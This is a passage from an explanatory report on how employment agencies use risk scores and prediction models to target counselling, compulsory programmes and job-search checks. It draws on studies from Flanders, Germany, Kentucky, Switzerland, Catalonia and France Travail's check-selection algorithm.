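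Counselling raised employment on average, but its effect fell sharply as predicted risk rose. STICERD's *VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors* (2026), a notice from a research centre at the London School of Economics, reports that counselling helps people find jobs sooner but does little for those most likely to stay unemployed. In a model calibrated to the Flemish data, assigning counselling by risk score alone did worse than assigning it at random. The invented example has the same pattern, with 18 points for assignment by risk and 21.5 for random assignment.

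The best rules in the study, however, combined risk with the predicted effect, and their welfare gains were nearly three times those of random assignment. Spinnewijn and colleagues stress the ratio of counselling's predicted effect to the person's predicted chance of finding a job. Dividing by that chance matters because the same increase in it saves more time for people who would otherwise wait longer. Someone with a constant 30% chance of finding work each month waits 3.3 months on average, and adding three percentage points saves about nine days. Someone with a 5% chance waits 20 months on average, and the same increase saves seven and a half months.

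Otto comes much closer to Karl on this ratio. Counselling adds 3 points to Otto's 10% chance of finding work in time, a ratio of 0.30. It adds 20 points to Karl's 60%, a ratio of 0.33. So an agency that cares about time spent unemployed has a reason to favour people at high risk, even if it gives them no special moral weight, as long as the help improves their chances of finding work.

The study also found no evidence that counselling becomes less effective for an individual the longer they are out of work, a concern that might lead an agency to offer it early. Those still unemployed after some months do have higher risks and respond less to counselling, but this is because the people who respond well tend to find jobs and leave. An agency that waits avoids spending money on people who were about to find work anyway, but it ends up offering counselling to people who benefit less from it.

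The figure of "nearly three times" comes from a calibrated model, and VDAB has not tested the combined rule by using it to assign people. The evidence that effects decline with risk is stronger, because it comes from comparing the actual outcomes of similar people. This finding applies to job search counselling in Flanders.

One objection to helping those who gain most first, whatever the programme, is that effects are much harder to estimate than risks. To measure a risk of 90% to within two points either way, with the usual 95% confidence, an agency needs just under 900 people who got no help. To measure a fall from 90% to 87% with the same precision, it needs about 2,000 people who got help and another 2,000 who did not. It also needs some assurance that the two groups were alike to begin with. A new programme has no past participants, so an agency that wants to assign people by how much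 they would gain must first assign some of them in another way.

A programme can also have an effect without helping anybody. Hall and colleagues studied a nationwide activation programme for young people in Sweden. Those with a high predicted chance of finding work responded to the *threat* of having to take part, while those with weak prospects did not. If an agency ranked young people by this effect, it would assign its compulsory programme to those with the best prospects because they wanted to avoid it. That may well be efficient, but it differs from what people usually mean when they say that help should go to those who benefit most.

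### When people at high risk gain more

A German experiment had nearly the opposite result from the Flemish study. *Learning about Job Search* (Altmann, Falk and colleagues, 2017) followed roughly 54,000 people who had recently become unemployed. Between October 2010 and January 2011, a lottery decided who would get a short brochure in the post. It described the state of the labour market, explained that job-finding rates fall as unemployment goes on, set out the benefits of work for health and family life, and listed ways to look for a job. It also told readers that frustration was normal and encouraged them to keep going. The control group got the same service from the employment agency but no brochure.

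Over the following year, people who got the brochure worked 1.2 to 1.4 days more than the others and earned €139 to €147 more. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The researchers then used characteristics recorded before the experiment to identify those likely to be out of work for longest. In that group, the brochure added 4.7 days of work and about €450 in earnings. Both increases were around 4% and are unlikely to be due to chance.

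Splitting people by predicted risk can create a false effect if the same records are used to predict risk and to measure the effect. Altmann and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis many times, using one half of the data to predict risk and the other half to measure the effect. The estimates barely changed.

Intensity alone does not explain why some programmes help people at high risk and others do not, because a brochure is lighter than counselling. Part of the explanation may be that "high risk" described different people in Germany and Flanders. The German sample contained only citizens between 25 and 50, and nobody who had registered again after a labour market programme. It therefore left out many of the people who would score worst in Flanders, such as older workers and recent migrants. A person at high risk in the German experiment may have been more like Lena than like Otto.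 Germany was also recovering strongly from the recession, so a little encouragement may have helped more than usual.

The brochure cost less than €1 to print and post. An agency hardly needs a priority rule for something like this, because it can send a copy to every jobseeker even if most will get nothing out of it. Priority matters for scarcer resources, above all counsellors' time.

Automated advice is another cheap measure that seems to do more for people further from work. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which an online job search platform suggested suitable occupations to long-term unemployed people. Those who got the suggestions searched more widely and were more likely to find a stable job, and the effects were larger for those who had been out of work longer. In Flanders,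 by contrast, people who had been unemployed longer responded less to counselling. One possible reason for the difference is that the suggestions addressed a specific problem, searching in too few occupations, which may be more common among people who have searched for a long time without success.

Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2025), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, examined an expensive programme, a job guarantee that paid the full cost of a job for up to two years for long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. By comparing people just above and just below the age limit, they found that taking part raised unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points two years after the programme had ended. Strictly, this result applies to people close to 50, not to those close to retirement. Still, the effect is very large for a group that many agencies would regard as hopeless,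 and it came from the kind of subsidised job that AMAS does not count as a success.

Intensive help can also go wrong. In *Stepping stone or Exit Path*, Arendt and Bolvig (2026) report a randomised trial of a programme that gave disadvantaged unemployed people on-the-job training and a few hours of paid work. The programme moved participants into part-time work faster, but it also permanently raised the share of the most disadvantaged who drew a disability pension, which was not its purpose. An agency that counts every exit from the register as a success would count those pensions as successes.

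### What better assignment might gain

Economists can use past records to estimate how much an agency would gain by assigning people to programmes differently. The usual tool is a *causal forest*, a relative of the random forest that Flanders uses for its risk scores. An ordinary decision tree splits people into groups with different outcomes, while a causal tree looks for groups in which a programme has different effects, estimated by comparing participants with non-participants. A causal forest averages many such trees. The researchers then simulate assigning each person to the programme with the largest estimated effect and add up the predicted results.

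*Priority to Unemployed Immigrants*, by Lechner, Cockx and Bollens, evaluates training programmes in Flanders. All the programmes raised employment after the *lock-in* period, when participants are busy with a course and look for work less. Effects varied a lot from person to person, and reassigning people could make the programmes considerably more effective. A much simpler rule, which gave priority to people with low employability, achieved about half the gains of more sophisticated rules. Most of the people it prioritised were recent migrants.

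Evidence from Flanders therefore supports opposite rules. Counselling there does least for people at the greatest risk, while training does more for those who are hard to employ. The two studies used different methods and defined the groups differently, so the contrast may be less clear than it looks. But we would expect such a contrast if the right order depends on the programme. A recent migrant without a local qualification, for example, plausibly benefits more from a vocational course than from advice on applications.

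Swiss data support the same conclusion for job search programmes, but for a more discouraging reason. *Heterogeneous Employment Effects of Job Search Programmes* (2017) reports that participants were less likely to have a job during the first six months, and that this effect later faded. People with poor job prospects lost least because they had fewer chances of work to miss while on a course. The early losses would have been about 22% smaller if caseworkers had mainly sent clients they rated as hard to employ. Here the largest-effect rule means choosing the people the programme harms least, and an agency might reasonably ask whether to run it at all.

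*Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed* (Goller, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 302,626 welfare recipients in Germany, most of them long-term unemployed. It compared three programmes: training in how to apply for jobs, help with obstacles to employment, and placement by private firms. All three raised employment on average, and people with a worse employment history generally gained more. Yet the places had gone, on average, to people with somewhat better employment histories. The men who took part had worked 293 days in the previous five years, compared with 224 for those who did not, and the women 178 days compared with 138.

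Assigning people to the three programmes at random would have worked as well as what the job centres did. Sending each person to the programme with the largest estimated effect for them would have raised the effect by 14% among those who changed programme. A simple rule that caseworkers could follow by hand would have raised it by 6%. These gains are modest. If a programme adds 50 days of work over three years, a 14% increase adds one more week.

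Simulated gains like these need some discounting, because the researchers did not run a lottery and had to assume that their data captured every important difference between participants and non-participants. A simple comparison of the two groups would mislead. Male participants worked 69 days more than other men in the three years after the programmes started, but they had also worked 69 days more in the five years before. Goller and colleagues adjusted for work history and much else. They also ran a *placebo test*, which checks for an effect where none can exist, typically before a programme has begun. Their fourth programme, unpaid training inside firms, failed the test, so they dropped it from the main analysis. The failure shows that even very rich administrative data can leave out something important.

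Choosing the programme with the highest estimated gain for each person also tends to overstate that gain. Suppose that three programmes would help a jobseeker equally, and that each estimate is typically off by 20 days in either direction. The highest of the three estimates will be about 17 days too high on average. An agency that chose that programme would expect it to help more than the others, but it would not. Analysts can avoid this error by using one part of the data to choose programmes and another to measure the gains, as Altmann and colleagues did for a similar purpose.

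Places and jobs are limited too. If an agency followed a simulation that assigned thousands more people to the best programme, it would have to find more teachers, who may be worse than the current ones. Participants who find work may also take jobs that other jobseekers would have got. Altmann and colleagues cite a French experiment in which a placement programme reduced employment among people who were not in it. A simulation that adds up individual effects leaves out such losses.

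Agencies could probably assign people better than they do, since the German job centres did no better than random assignment. The exact percentages are less certain, and a trial that assigned some people by the new rule and others by the old one would be more useful than another simulation.

### How much more should the worst-off count?

The three rules are not the only options. *Inequality-averse targeting* is a compromise in which the agency looks at how much each person would gain but gives more weight to gains for people who start with less. Economists often express this with a formula from the study of income inequality. If $c_i$ is person $i$'s chance of finding work in time, the agency tries to make the following sum as large as possible:

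$$W = \sum_i \frac{c_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When $\varepsilon$ equals 1, the logarithm of $c_i$ replaces the fraction. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how much the agency dislikes inequality. If it is 0, a point counts the same for everyone, and the agency first serves the people who would gain most. As $\varepsilon$ rises, gains for people with poor chances count for more.

Counselling raises Otto's chance from 10% to 13% and Karl's from 60% to 80%. With $\varepsilon$ at 0, Karl's gain counts 6.7 times as much as Otto's. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, gains are compared by proportional increase, which is 30% for Otto and 33% for Karl, so Karl still comes first, but narrowly. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, Otto's gain counts more than five times as much as Karl's. Otto comes first once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.05.

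The formula has a clear advantage over serving the highest risks first. If counselling did nothing for Otto, the formula would not give him a place at any value of $\varepsilon$, and the agency would have to look for something else that might help him. A rule based on risk alone would still give him a place. The formula also makes the value judgment visible, because a minister or parliament has to choose $\varepsilon$ and can be asked to defend the choice.

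Nobody has strong moral intuitions about whether $\varepsilon$ should be 1.0 or 1.1, but in this example the difference decides which man gets the place. The estimates of counselling's effect are also imprecise. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, Otto would rank above Karl if counselling cut Otto's risk by 4 points instead of 3, and a one-point difference is well within the error of most studies. An agency could reasonably treat such cases as ties and draw lots, which would also give it the randomised comparison it needs to estimate the effects better.

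The agency must also decide what counts as being worst off. The formula puts Otto first because he is unlikely to find work. But if he owns his house and has a working wife, while Karl is behind with the rent and has two children, many people would say Karl is in greater need. The agency could replace the risk score in the formula with income, debts or family circumstances, and the order would change again.

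## What counts as an intervention, and how much of it should there be?

Karl and Otto would presumably both have accepted the counselling they were competing for, but jobseekers do not always want what an agency does in response to a risk score. The agency can offer someone with a high score an hour with a counsellor, but it can also order them to attend a workshop, transfer them to a private firm, or check whether they have been looking for work.

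### The same score as help or as a burden

Whether a score is good news for a jobseeker, and how much harm a mistake does, depends on what the employment service does with the score. In Flanders, a jobseeker with a poor score moves to the front of the queue for a counsellor. In the United States, the jobseeker gets a letter about a legal duty to attend employment services. In Sweden, a statistical assessment helps to decide who goes to private job coaches under the Rusta och matcha ("equip and match") programme. France is testing a model that selects jobseekers for checks.

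| What the score triggers | Rightly selected | Wrongly selected |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of counselling | Earlier help | A wasted place, which the person can decline |
| Compulsory attendance | Help, wanted or not | Lost hours, and lost benefit for not turning up |
| Transfer to a private firm | Help, if the firm is good | A fee for a job the person would have found anyway |
| Check on job search | A breach comes to light | Having to prove an effort the person did make |

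Suppose that a jobseeker has a probability $p$ of being someone the intervention is meant for. Let $b$ be the good it does when it reaches such a person, and $c$ the harm it does when it falls on someone else. If places are not scarce, selecting the jobseeker is worthwhile when $p\,b$ exceeds $(1-p)\,c$, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wasted counselling place does a tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the agency should offer counselling to anyone with a probability above 9%. If a mistaken check does as much harm as a justified one does good, the threshold for checks is 50%, and it rises to 75% if a mistaken check does three times as much harm. The agency should therefore offer counselling to a jobseeker at 30% but not check them. If an agency uses a model for imposing duties that was built for offering help, it needs a new threshold, even if the model is equally accurate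 in both uses.

### The Kentucky experiment

The American scheme combines help with compulsion, and Kentucky tested it with a lottery, which Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) describe in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* A model scored each new claimant from 1 to 20 according to the share of their benefit entitlement it predicted they would use up. Local offices filled their places from the highest score down. When an office had some places left but not enough for everyone with the next score, the university centre that ran the model drew lots. If ten claimants had a score of 16 and seven places remained, seven of them had to attend and three did not. People in the same draw had the same score and had claimed at the same office in the same week, so any later difference between those who had to attend and those who did not must come from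 the programme or from chance.

The design leaves people without a place only when the office runs out, but it produces few usable cases. Between October 1994 and June 1996, Kentucky's economy was so strong that offices often had room for every claimant. They selected 83% of 57,779 people, so a programme for those at high risk became compulsory for most of the unemployed. Only 1,981 people took part in a draw, of whom 1,236 had to attend and 745 did not have to.

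The letter to those selected promised an assessment of their needs and help finding a good job. It also said, "You are obligated under the law to participate", and warned that they could lose their benefit if they did not attend. Of those who came to the first session, staff referred 77% to job search workshops and similar services, which typically took four to six hours, and about 14% to education or training.

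| Outcome | Effect of having to attend |
|---|---|
| Weeks on benefit | 2.2 fewer |
| Benefit received | $143 less |
| Share who exhausted their benefit | 2.4 percentage points lower |
| Earnings in the year after the claim | $1,054 higher |

The first two results do not fit together. Claimants received about $168 a week, so 2.2 fewer weeks should have saved around $370, but $143 is less than one week's benefit. Black and colleagues attribute part of the gap to people who claimed twice in a year, because the records sometimes included the second claim in the amount paid but not in the number of weeks. They conclude that 2.2 weeks is probably somewhat too high. The $143 is also uncertain, as it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Even so, the programme cost the benefit system only about $12 per person, or $22 including setup, not counting long training courses from outside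 providers.

Most of the programme's effect on who was still claiming came from people who had not yet attended anything. The letter typically arrived in the third or fourth week of a claim, before any workshop. At about that point, 13% of those who had to attend stopped claiming, compared with 4% of the others. This gap was three quarters of the largest gap between the two groups at any point. In Britain, claimants also began to leave benefit in greater numbers as soon as they heard about a compulsory interview held after six months on benefit.

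Economists explain this by *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to try less hard to avoid what they are insured against. A duty to attend takes up free time, which is a small burden for someone who wants the workshop and a larger one for someone who could find a job but is in no hurry. Someone with an undeclared job may also be unable to attend during working hours. Kentucky's earnings records contain only declared work, so part of the $1,054 may be money that people were already earning but had not previously declared.

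Compulsory services can work mainly through the help they provide or mainly as a deterrent. During the recession that began in 2007, individual counselling accounted for most of the effect of a compulsory programme in Nevada, while programmes in Florida and Idaho worked only by making benefits more trouble to claim. A legal requirement for "services" could cover any of these programmes.

### Whose success was it?

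From a finance ministry's point of view, the Kentucky programme succeeded. It probably saved several times what it cost, and the people who had to attend also earned more.

But the programme's effect on benefit exhaustion, the outcome that Congress had chosen, was too small to distinguish from chance. Black and colleagues believe that those who left on getting the letter were mostly people who could find work easily. If so, few of them would have claimed for the full 26 weeks anyway, which would help explain the small effect. Consistent with this, an earlier version of the paper, Black, Smith and colleagues (2002), finds the largest effects among people who would otherwise have spent a moderate time on benefit.

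Claimants with the highest scores did not clearly gain the most. The requirement to attend cut time on benefit by 2.2 weeks for people with scores of 6 to 13, 1.9 weeks for scores of 14 and 15, 3.1 weeks for a score of 16, and 1.9 weeks for scores of 17 to 19. Each group had only 390 to 652 people, so a modest trend could have gone undetected. Still, the experiment does not support the scheme's assumption that people at higher risk gain more.

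Judging the programme by job quality is harder. The gain in earnings was $525 in the first three months and $344 in the next three, and after that it disappeared. This suggests that people who had to attend got back to work sooner, but not into better-paid work. They were also about a third more likely to stop claiming and later start again. Black and colleagues take this as a sign that the letter led people to accept less suitable jobs. But they found no loss of earnings over the first year and a half, so any harm seems to have been small.

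The averages may still hide people who fared badly. Hanna, who left the register to look after her father, might have wanted to keep claiming while she looked for a job that fitted around his care. If she had been ordered by letter to spend a morning at the employment office and had nobody to sit with him, she might have given up her benefit instead. The agency would have recorded fewer weeks of benefit and a small saving. Since more people in the group that had to attend had earnings in the first three months, many of those who left must have gone to jobs. But a minority may have been like Hanna, and a fair account would subtract their losses from the savings. It would also put some value on the free time that claimants gave up. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of costs and savings leaves this out.

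Under the goal of personal choice, the programme fails by design, because the deterrent works only if people cannot refuse.

### Being assigned and taking part

The Kentucky figures measure the effect of being required to attend, which is different from the effect of attending. Of the people the offices referred to a service, 61% completed at least one and 32% received none, mostly because they had gone back to work or stopped claiming benefits.

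The same distinction matters wherever an agency sends people to someone else for help, as Sweden does with Rusta och matcha. In an invented example, a lottery assigns 1,000 jobseekers to a private coach and leaves another 1,000 without one.

| | People | In work after a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned and started coaching | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Assigned but never started | 400 | 130 | 32.5% |
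| All assigned | 1,000 | 430 | 43% |
| Not assigned | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |

The coaching firm might compare its clients' 50% with the 40% among people without a coach, and report a gain of ten points. That comparison is unfair, because those who turned up had better prospects to begin with. The lottery supports a gain of three points for everyone assigned. If coaching did nothing for the 400 who never started, the 600 who did must account for the whole gain, so the effect of taking part is

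$$\frac{\text{effect of being assigned}}{\text{share of those assigned who take part}} = \frac{3}{0.6} = 5 \text{ points}$$

(This version assumes that nobody in the other group gets a coach. If some do, their share has to be subtracted from the 0.6.)

Three points and five points are both correct, but people with different interests will tend to quote different figures. The firm can fairly say that its coaching adds five points for those who receive it. An agency deciding whether to assign another 1,000 people should expect a gain of three, since many of them won't turn up either. If it pays a fee for everyone assigned, it should divide the total cost by the 30 extra people in work.

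The formula fails when assignment itself changes what people do. About 67% of the Kentucky claimants who were referred to a service started one, and dividing 2.2 weeks by 0.67 gives 3.3 weeks. Treating that figure as the effect of attending the workshops would count the departures of people who left to avoid them. For a compulsory programme, a simple lottery can often establish only the effect of assignment. To separate the effect of the threat from that of the help, an agency would need a third group that is offered the same workshops but not required to attend.

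### France Travail's algorithm for checks

France Travail, the French employment service, also checks whether jobseekers are looking for work and can sanction those who are not. In July 2026 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, working with Radio France, revealed an internal document about a model that selects people for these checks. Jonniaux (2026) reports in *France Travail utilise un algorithme IA pour repérer et contrôler les chômeurs* that the agency trained the model on the results of 60,000 earlier checks. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reports a test on 7,000 files and says the model does not itself impose sanctions.

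The model uses 26 criteria. Those listed in 24matins' *France Travail et l'IA des contrôles, pourquoi le sujet crispe* (2026) include whether a jobseeker has put a CV on the agency's website, whether they are looking for work in an occupation with labour shortages, their level of education, how long they have been registered, and whether they have missed appointments. A missed appointment may reflect a jobseeker's effort. Education and time on the register are also standard inputs to models that agencies use to offer help, and a person can search hard and still be out of work for a long time.

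The trial covers people who left their last job under a *rupture conventionnelle*, an agreement between employer and employee to end a contract. France Travail is considering extending the model to other groups and producing new monthly lists of people to check. The model could eventually score more than six million people, partly because recipients of the French minimum income now have to register with the agency.

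France Travail made its case for change before the model existed. *Evolutions du contrôle de la recherche d'emploi* (2024), the agency's slides for a working group in June 2024, presents the previous procedure as slow and difficult to apply fairly. Martin (2026), in *France Travail*, reports that the agency put the selection model to its ethics committee in December 2025. A reasonable argument for such a model is that, if the agency carries out a fixed number of checks, better selection means fewer people who have done nothing wrong have to prove it.

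La Quadrature du Net calls the system social sorting and expects it to hurt the most vulnerable people most. France's national audit office had already warned in January 2026 that the agency's use of AI carried high risks concerning personal data, transparency and bias. The argument about fewer needless checks also assumes that the total number of checks stays fixed, but it is rising. La Quadrature du Net's second document, *France Travail expérimente une IA générative de contrôle* (2026), published in October, describes a generative AI tool that would summarise a jobseeker's file and prepare the conclusions of a check for staff to approve. It reports that the agency expects the time saved to help it carry out 1.5 million checks in 2027 with the same number of staff. That is 400,000 more than in 2026, and about one for every four people on the register.

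The document also includes the aim of making checks systematic by 2030. La Quadrature du Net, which is campaigning for the project's withdrawal, infers that the tool would then select people and question them by email or text message with little human involvement. The agency itself set the 2027 target.

France Travail also uses AI to offer help. franceinfo's *France Travail utilise l'intelligence artificielle pour faciliter le retour à l'emploi* (2026) describes MatchFT, a tool that identifies suitable candidates, and reports that the training rate rose by 17% in the six regions that tested it. The agency says in the article that it wants to use the time saved to support jobseekers. Both tools free up staff time, and whether the agency spends that time on more counselling or more checks is a political choice.

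A model trained on past checks learns to predict what inspectors found. If it leads them to more breaches per check, that would not show that the checks help anyone into work. France Travail already carries out some checks at random, according to La Quadrature du Net, so it could compare how often those checks and the model's uncover a breach. To learn whether checks help people into work, it could draw lots among people with similar scores, as Kentucky did, to decide whom to check, and then follow both groups' jobs and earnings as well as their sanctions.

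### How many places should there be?

An agency also has to decide how many people to serve. This is a value choice as well as a financial one, because it determines how many people in need the agency is prepared to miss.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* measures this with the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Its model accounts for 15% of the variation in the length of unemployment spells ($R^2$ = 0.15), which is typical for predictions of this kind. The paper then estimates what share of the long-term unemployed an agency would reach if it served those with the longest predicted spells. The results below are applied to 10,000 new spells, of which 1,500 will last more than a year.

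| Places | Long-term unemployed reached | Long-term unemployed missed | Places for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 1,080 | 580 |
| 2,500 | 840 | 660 | 1,660 |
| 4,000 | 1,125 | 375 | 2,875 |

In theory, 1,500 places would be enough for everyone who needs one, but an agency using this model needs about 4,000 to reach three quarters of them.

It could instead try to improve the model. To compare the two, the paper uses the *prediction-access ratio*:

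$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{gain from slightly more places}}{\text{gain from slightly better prediction}}$$

The gain is the increase in the share of the long-term unemployed whom the agency reaches. The paper measures places as a share of all jobseekers and prediction by $R^2$, and raises each by the same amount. Take its simplified mathematical model, with an $R^2$ of 0.15 and places for 15% of jobseekers. Places for one more percent of jobseekers would raise the share reached by about 1.6 percentage points, while raising $R^2$ from 0.15 to 0.16 would add about 0.7. The ratio is therefore about 2.4. More places are the better purchase as long as

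$$\frac{\text{cost of more places}}{\text{cost of better prediction}} < \text{PAR}$$

In the simplified model, the ratio is at least 1 whenever $R^2$ is between 0.15 and 0.85, between 3% and 50% of jobseekers are at risk, and there are no more places than people at risk. It is much larger when places are very scarce. Better prediction has the advantage at the two extremes of accuracy. If an agency knows almost nothing about its clients, a little information helps a lot. If its predictions are nearly perfect and it has exactly as many places as it needs, correcting one of the last errors gives a place to someone at risk who would have missed out. Most agencies are somewhere in between. The German results broadly match the theory, although real unemployment spells do not meet its assumptions.

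A simpler model may also be good enough. A decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on a sheet of paper, reached between 1% and 8% fewer of the people at risk than the full model. An agency could make up the difference with some extra places, and its counsellors could explain the rule.

The choice between hiring counsellors and hiring analysts depends on cost as well as the ratio, and extra places can cost far more than better prediction. 24matins reports that France Travail committed €18.7 million to AI of all kinds between 2023 and 2025. If a counsellor costs €50,000 a year and works 1,600 hours, the same money would buy almost 600,000 hours, or ten hours each for 60,000 people, who make up 1% of those on the register. At a ratio of 2.4, raising $R^2$ by 0.01 would be the better purchase if it cost less than about €8 million. A large agency might well manage that, since a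 model costs little more to run for six million people than for 60,000, but it would have to find information that improves the forecast, which is difficult.

The calculation also depends on an assumption in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* that giving a place to someone who does not need it does no harm. This is nearly true of an offer of counselling, apart from the cost. But if the 4,000 places were in compulsory workshops, 2,875 people who did not need them would have to attend, and "more places beat better prediction" would become an argument for imposing duties on more people. For checks, the case for accuracy is much stronger than the ratio suggests.

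### When the goal changes the budget

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* extends the comparison to other choices with a *welfare surface*. Imagine a map on which one direction is the number of places and the other is how much the agency knows about its clients. The height at each point is the good the agency would do if it chose people as well as it could with those places and that knowledge. The slope shows which investment would add most from where the agency is now. An agency with a fixed budget looks for the highest point it can afford. Unless one of the investments is already at its limit, an extra euro at that point does equal good in either direction; if it would do more good in one, the agency should move money there from the other.

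For Germany, the paper sorts the information into five groups: personal characteristics and place of residence, the person's situation just before registering, their last job, their employment history, and their past dealings with the employment agency. The last group provides most of the benefit. The paper has no figures for the cost of this information, so it assumes that each group costs as much as places for another 5% of jobseekers. On that assumption, an agency should first obtain the most useful information and then spend mainly on places. Flanders, which uses 400 characteristics, may have gone well past the point where more data help much, unless its data contain something that the German records lack.

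The height of the surface depends on what the agency counts as good. The German example counts only how many long-term unemployed people the agency reaches. The paper's other example, which shows how much this choice can matter, uses a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households to simulate a programme that pays poor families $100 a year. The programme must also spend $13 per household on interviews to find out who is poor. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, interviewing 20% of households and paying 5% is a good balance, and the programme should expand both as its budget grows.

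The paper then changes the goal by valuing each payment with the formula behind inequality-averse targeting, applied to household consumption with $\varepsilon$ set at 3. A payment to the very poorest now counts for much more than one to a family just below the line, so it matters more to distinguish between the two groups. The programme should therefore make fewer payments and carry out more interviews. The households, prices and budget are unchanged, and most people would see both goals as "helping the poor".

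The simulation also varies the size of the payments. With data on a fifth of households, a small budget does the most good when spent on large payments to a few households. Above a certain budget, the best plan switches abruptly to smaller payments to many households. The abrupt switch disappears when the programme can also choose how many households to interview.

Employment services face the same choice when they decide whether to give 1,000 people two hours of counselling or 100 people twenty hours, but they know much less about the result. A cash programme can use a formula to calculate the value of another $50 to a poor household, whereas an employment agency can only find out what a third hour of counselling adds by giving it to some people and not to others.

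## How good are the predictions, and do caseworkers use them?

Whether an agency should pay for better predictions depends on how good its current ones are and whether caseworkers use them. Many agencies let caseworkers disregard a jobseeker's score, and better predictions won't help if caseworkers don't act on them.

### What the accuracy measures count

In the invented example of 100 jobseekers from the first section, fifteen became long-term unemployed. With 20 counselling places the model picked out eight of them, and with 40 places it picked out twelve. The usual measures differ greatly between the two cases, even though the scores were the same.

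| Measure | Meaning | 20 places | 40 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all jobseekers classified correctly | 81% | 69% |
| Precision | Share of those selected who become long-term unemployed | 40% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | Share of the long-term unemployed who are selected | 53% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of everyone else who are selected | 14% | 33% |

An official who reports accuracy or precision will prefer 20 places, and one who reports sensitivity will prefer 40. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed jobseeker and an unnecessary place. Precision leaves out the people the agency misses, while sensitivity leaves out unnecessary places, so an agency can score 100% on sensitivity by classing everyone as high-risk.

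Analysts often compromise by choosing the threshold that maximises *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. This method implies a value judgement about the two kinds of error. In the example, finding one more of the fifteen adds 1/15 to J, while one more false alarm subtracts 1/85, so one missed person counts as much as 5.7 false alarms (85 ÷ 15). That ratio depends only on how common long-term unemployment is, not on what either error does to a person.

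The *area under the curve*, or AUC, avoids choosing a threshold. Suppose we draw one person at random from those who became long-term unemployed and another from those who did not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the first person the higher score:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_i > s_j \mid Y_i = 1,\; Y_j = 0)$$

Here $s$ is the risk score, $Y = 1$ means long-term unemployment, and a tie counts as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The curve that AUC refers to plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it gives weight to thresholds the agency would never use. If there are places for only 5% of jobseekers, the order at the very top matters, and two models with the same AUC can differ there.

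The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the model doubled everyone's estimated risk. *Calibration* is how closely the estimated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the people it gives a 30% risk will become long-term unemployed. This matters when people use the number itself to make decisions. Junquera and Kern give the example of a jobseeker who might move to another region if told their risk is 95%, but not if it were 55%.

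### Do complex models predict better?

Switzerland's employment services do not currently use statistical profiling, but their records are good enough to test it. In *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, Räz (2025) trained five models on one year's records, using 57 facts about each jobseeker, and then used them to predict the next year's outcomes. The models predicted whether a jobseeker would draw benefits in each of the first twelve months, which happened in about a fifth of cases.

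Three of the models were *black boxes*, which combine hundreds of decision trees, so nobody can follow how they produce a particular score. The other two, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, were interpretable. The explainable boosting machine adds up a separate curve for each fact about a jobseeker, plus some for pairs of facts, so a caseworker can read off how much the person's age or former income contributes to the score.

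| Model | Type | AUC, 2018 | AUC, 2019 (final test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme gradient boosting | Black box | 0.770 | 0.762 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.744 | 0.759 |
| Gradient boosting | Black box | 0.767 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.749 | 0.744 |

In the final test, the best black-box model had an AUC of 0.762 and logistic regression had 0.759. The gap had been wider the year before, and Räz could not explain why logistic regression caught up. On these figures, though, an agency loses very little predictive performance by using a model that its staff can inspect. Even an explainable boosting machine with only five main facts had an AUC of just under 0.74.

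Inspecting a model can also expose errors. The curve for former income had sudden jumps, so two people with nearly the same income could get noticeably different scores. An expert judged that the jumps were artefacts, and Räz smoothed them out, which modestly reduced accuracy.

These AUCs are typical of the field, where most fall between 0.7 and 0.8, but they are less impressive than they sound. To reach 80% of the future long-term unemployed, an agency using one of Räz's models would have to select about 49% of all jobseekers. If 20 in 100 become long-term unemployed, the agency would select 49 people to find 16, and two thirds of the places would go to people who did not need them. The models' true accuracy may be lower, because Räz does not know when officials entered some of the data, and a few predictors may contain information from later in the spell of unemployment.

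Better data seem to improve predictions more than better models do. *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment* (Mueller and Spinnewijn, 2023) reports that rich Swedish records more than double predictive power compared with standard social and demographic data. Most of the gain comes from employment history.

### Fixed rules against models in Catalonia

The Catalan employment service gives jobseekers between 0 and 139 points for employability. Its staff chose the weights by judgment, and the score covers skills, work experience and demand for the person's occupation, but not past unemployment. Junquera and Kern compared this score with models fitted to the service's own records from 2017 to 2020. They tested both on 11,082 unemployment spells from 2022. They left out people who had joined a programme, because it might have changed the outcome.

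The points score had an AUC of 0.593, not much better than guessing. Logistic regression reached 0.646 and a random forest 0.735. The next table gives some of the results per 100 unemployment spells, of which about 36 lasted a year or more.

| Method and threshold | Classed as high-risk | Long-term unemployed found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score, lower half of the scale | 80 | 30 | 45% |
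| Random forest, threshold that maximises J | 68 | 31 | 58% |
| Points score, lowest quarter of the scale | 7 | 3 | 64% |
| Random forest, stricter threshold for a limited budget | 23 | 14 | 70% |
| Nobody classed as high-risk | 0 | 0 | 64% |

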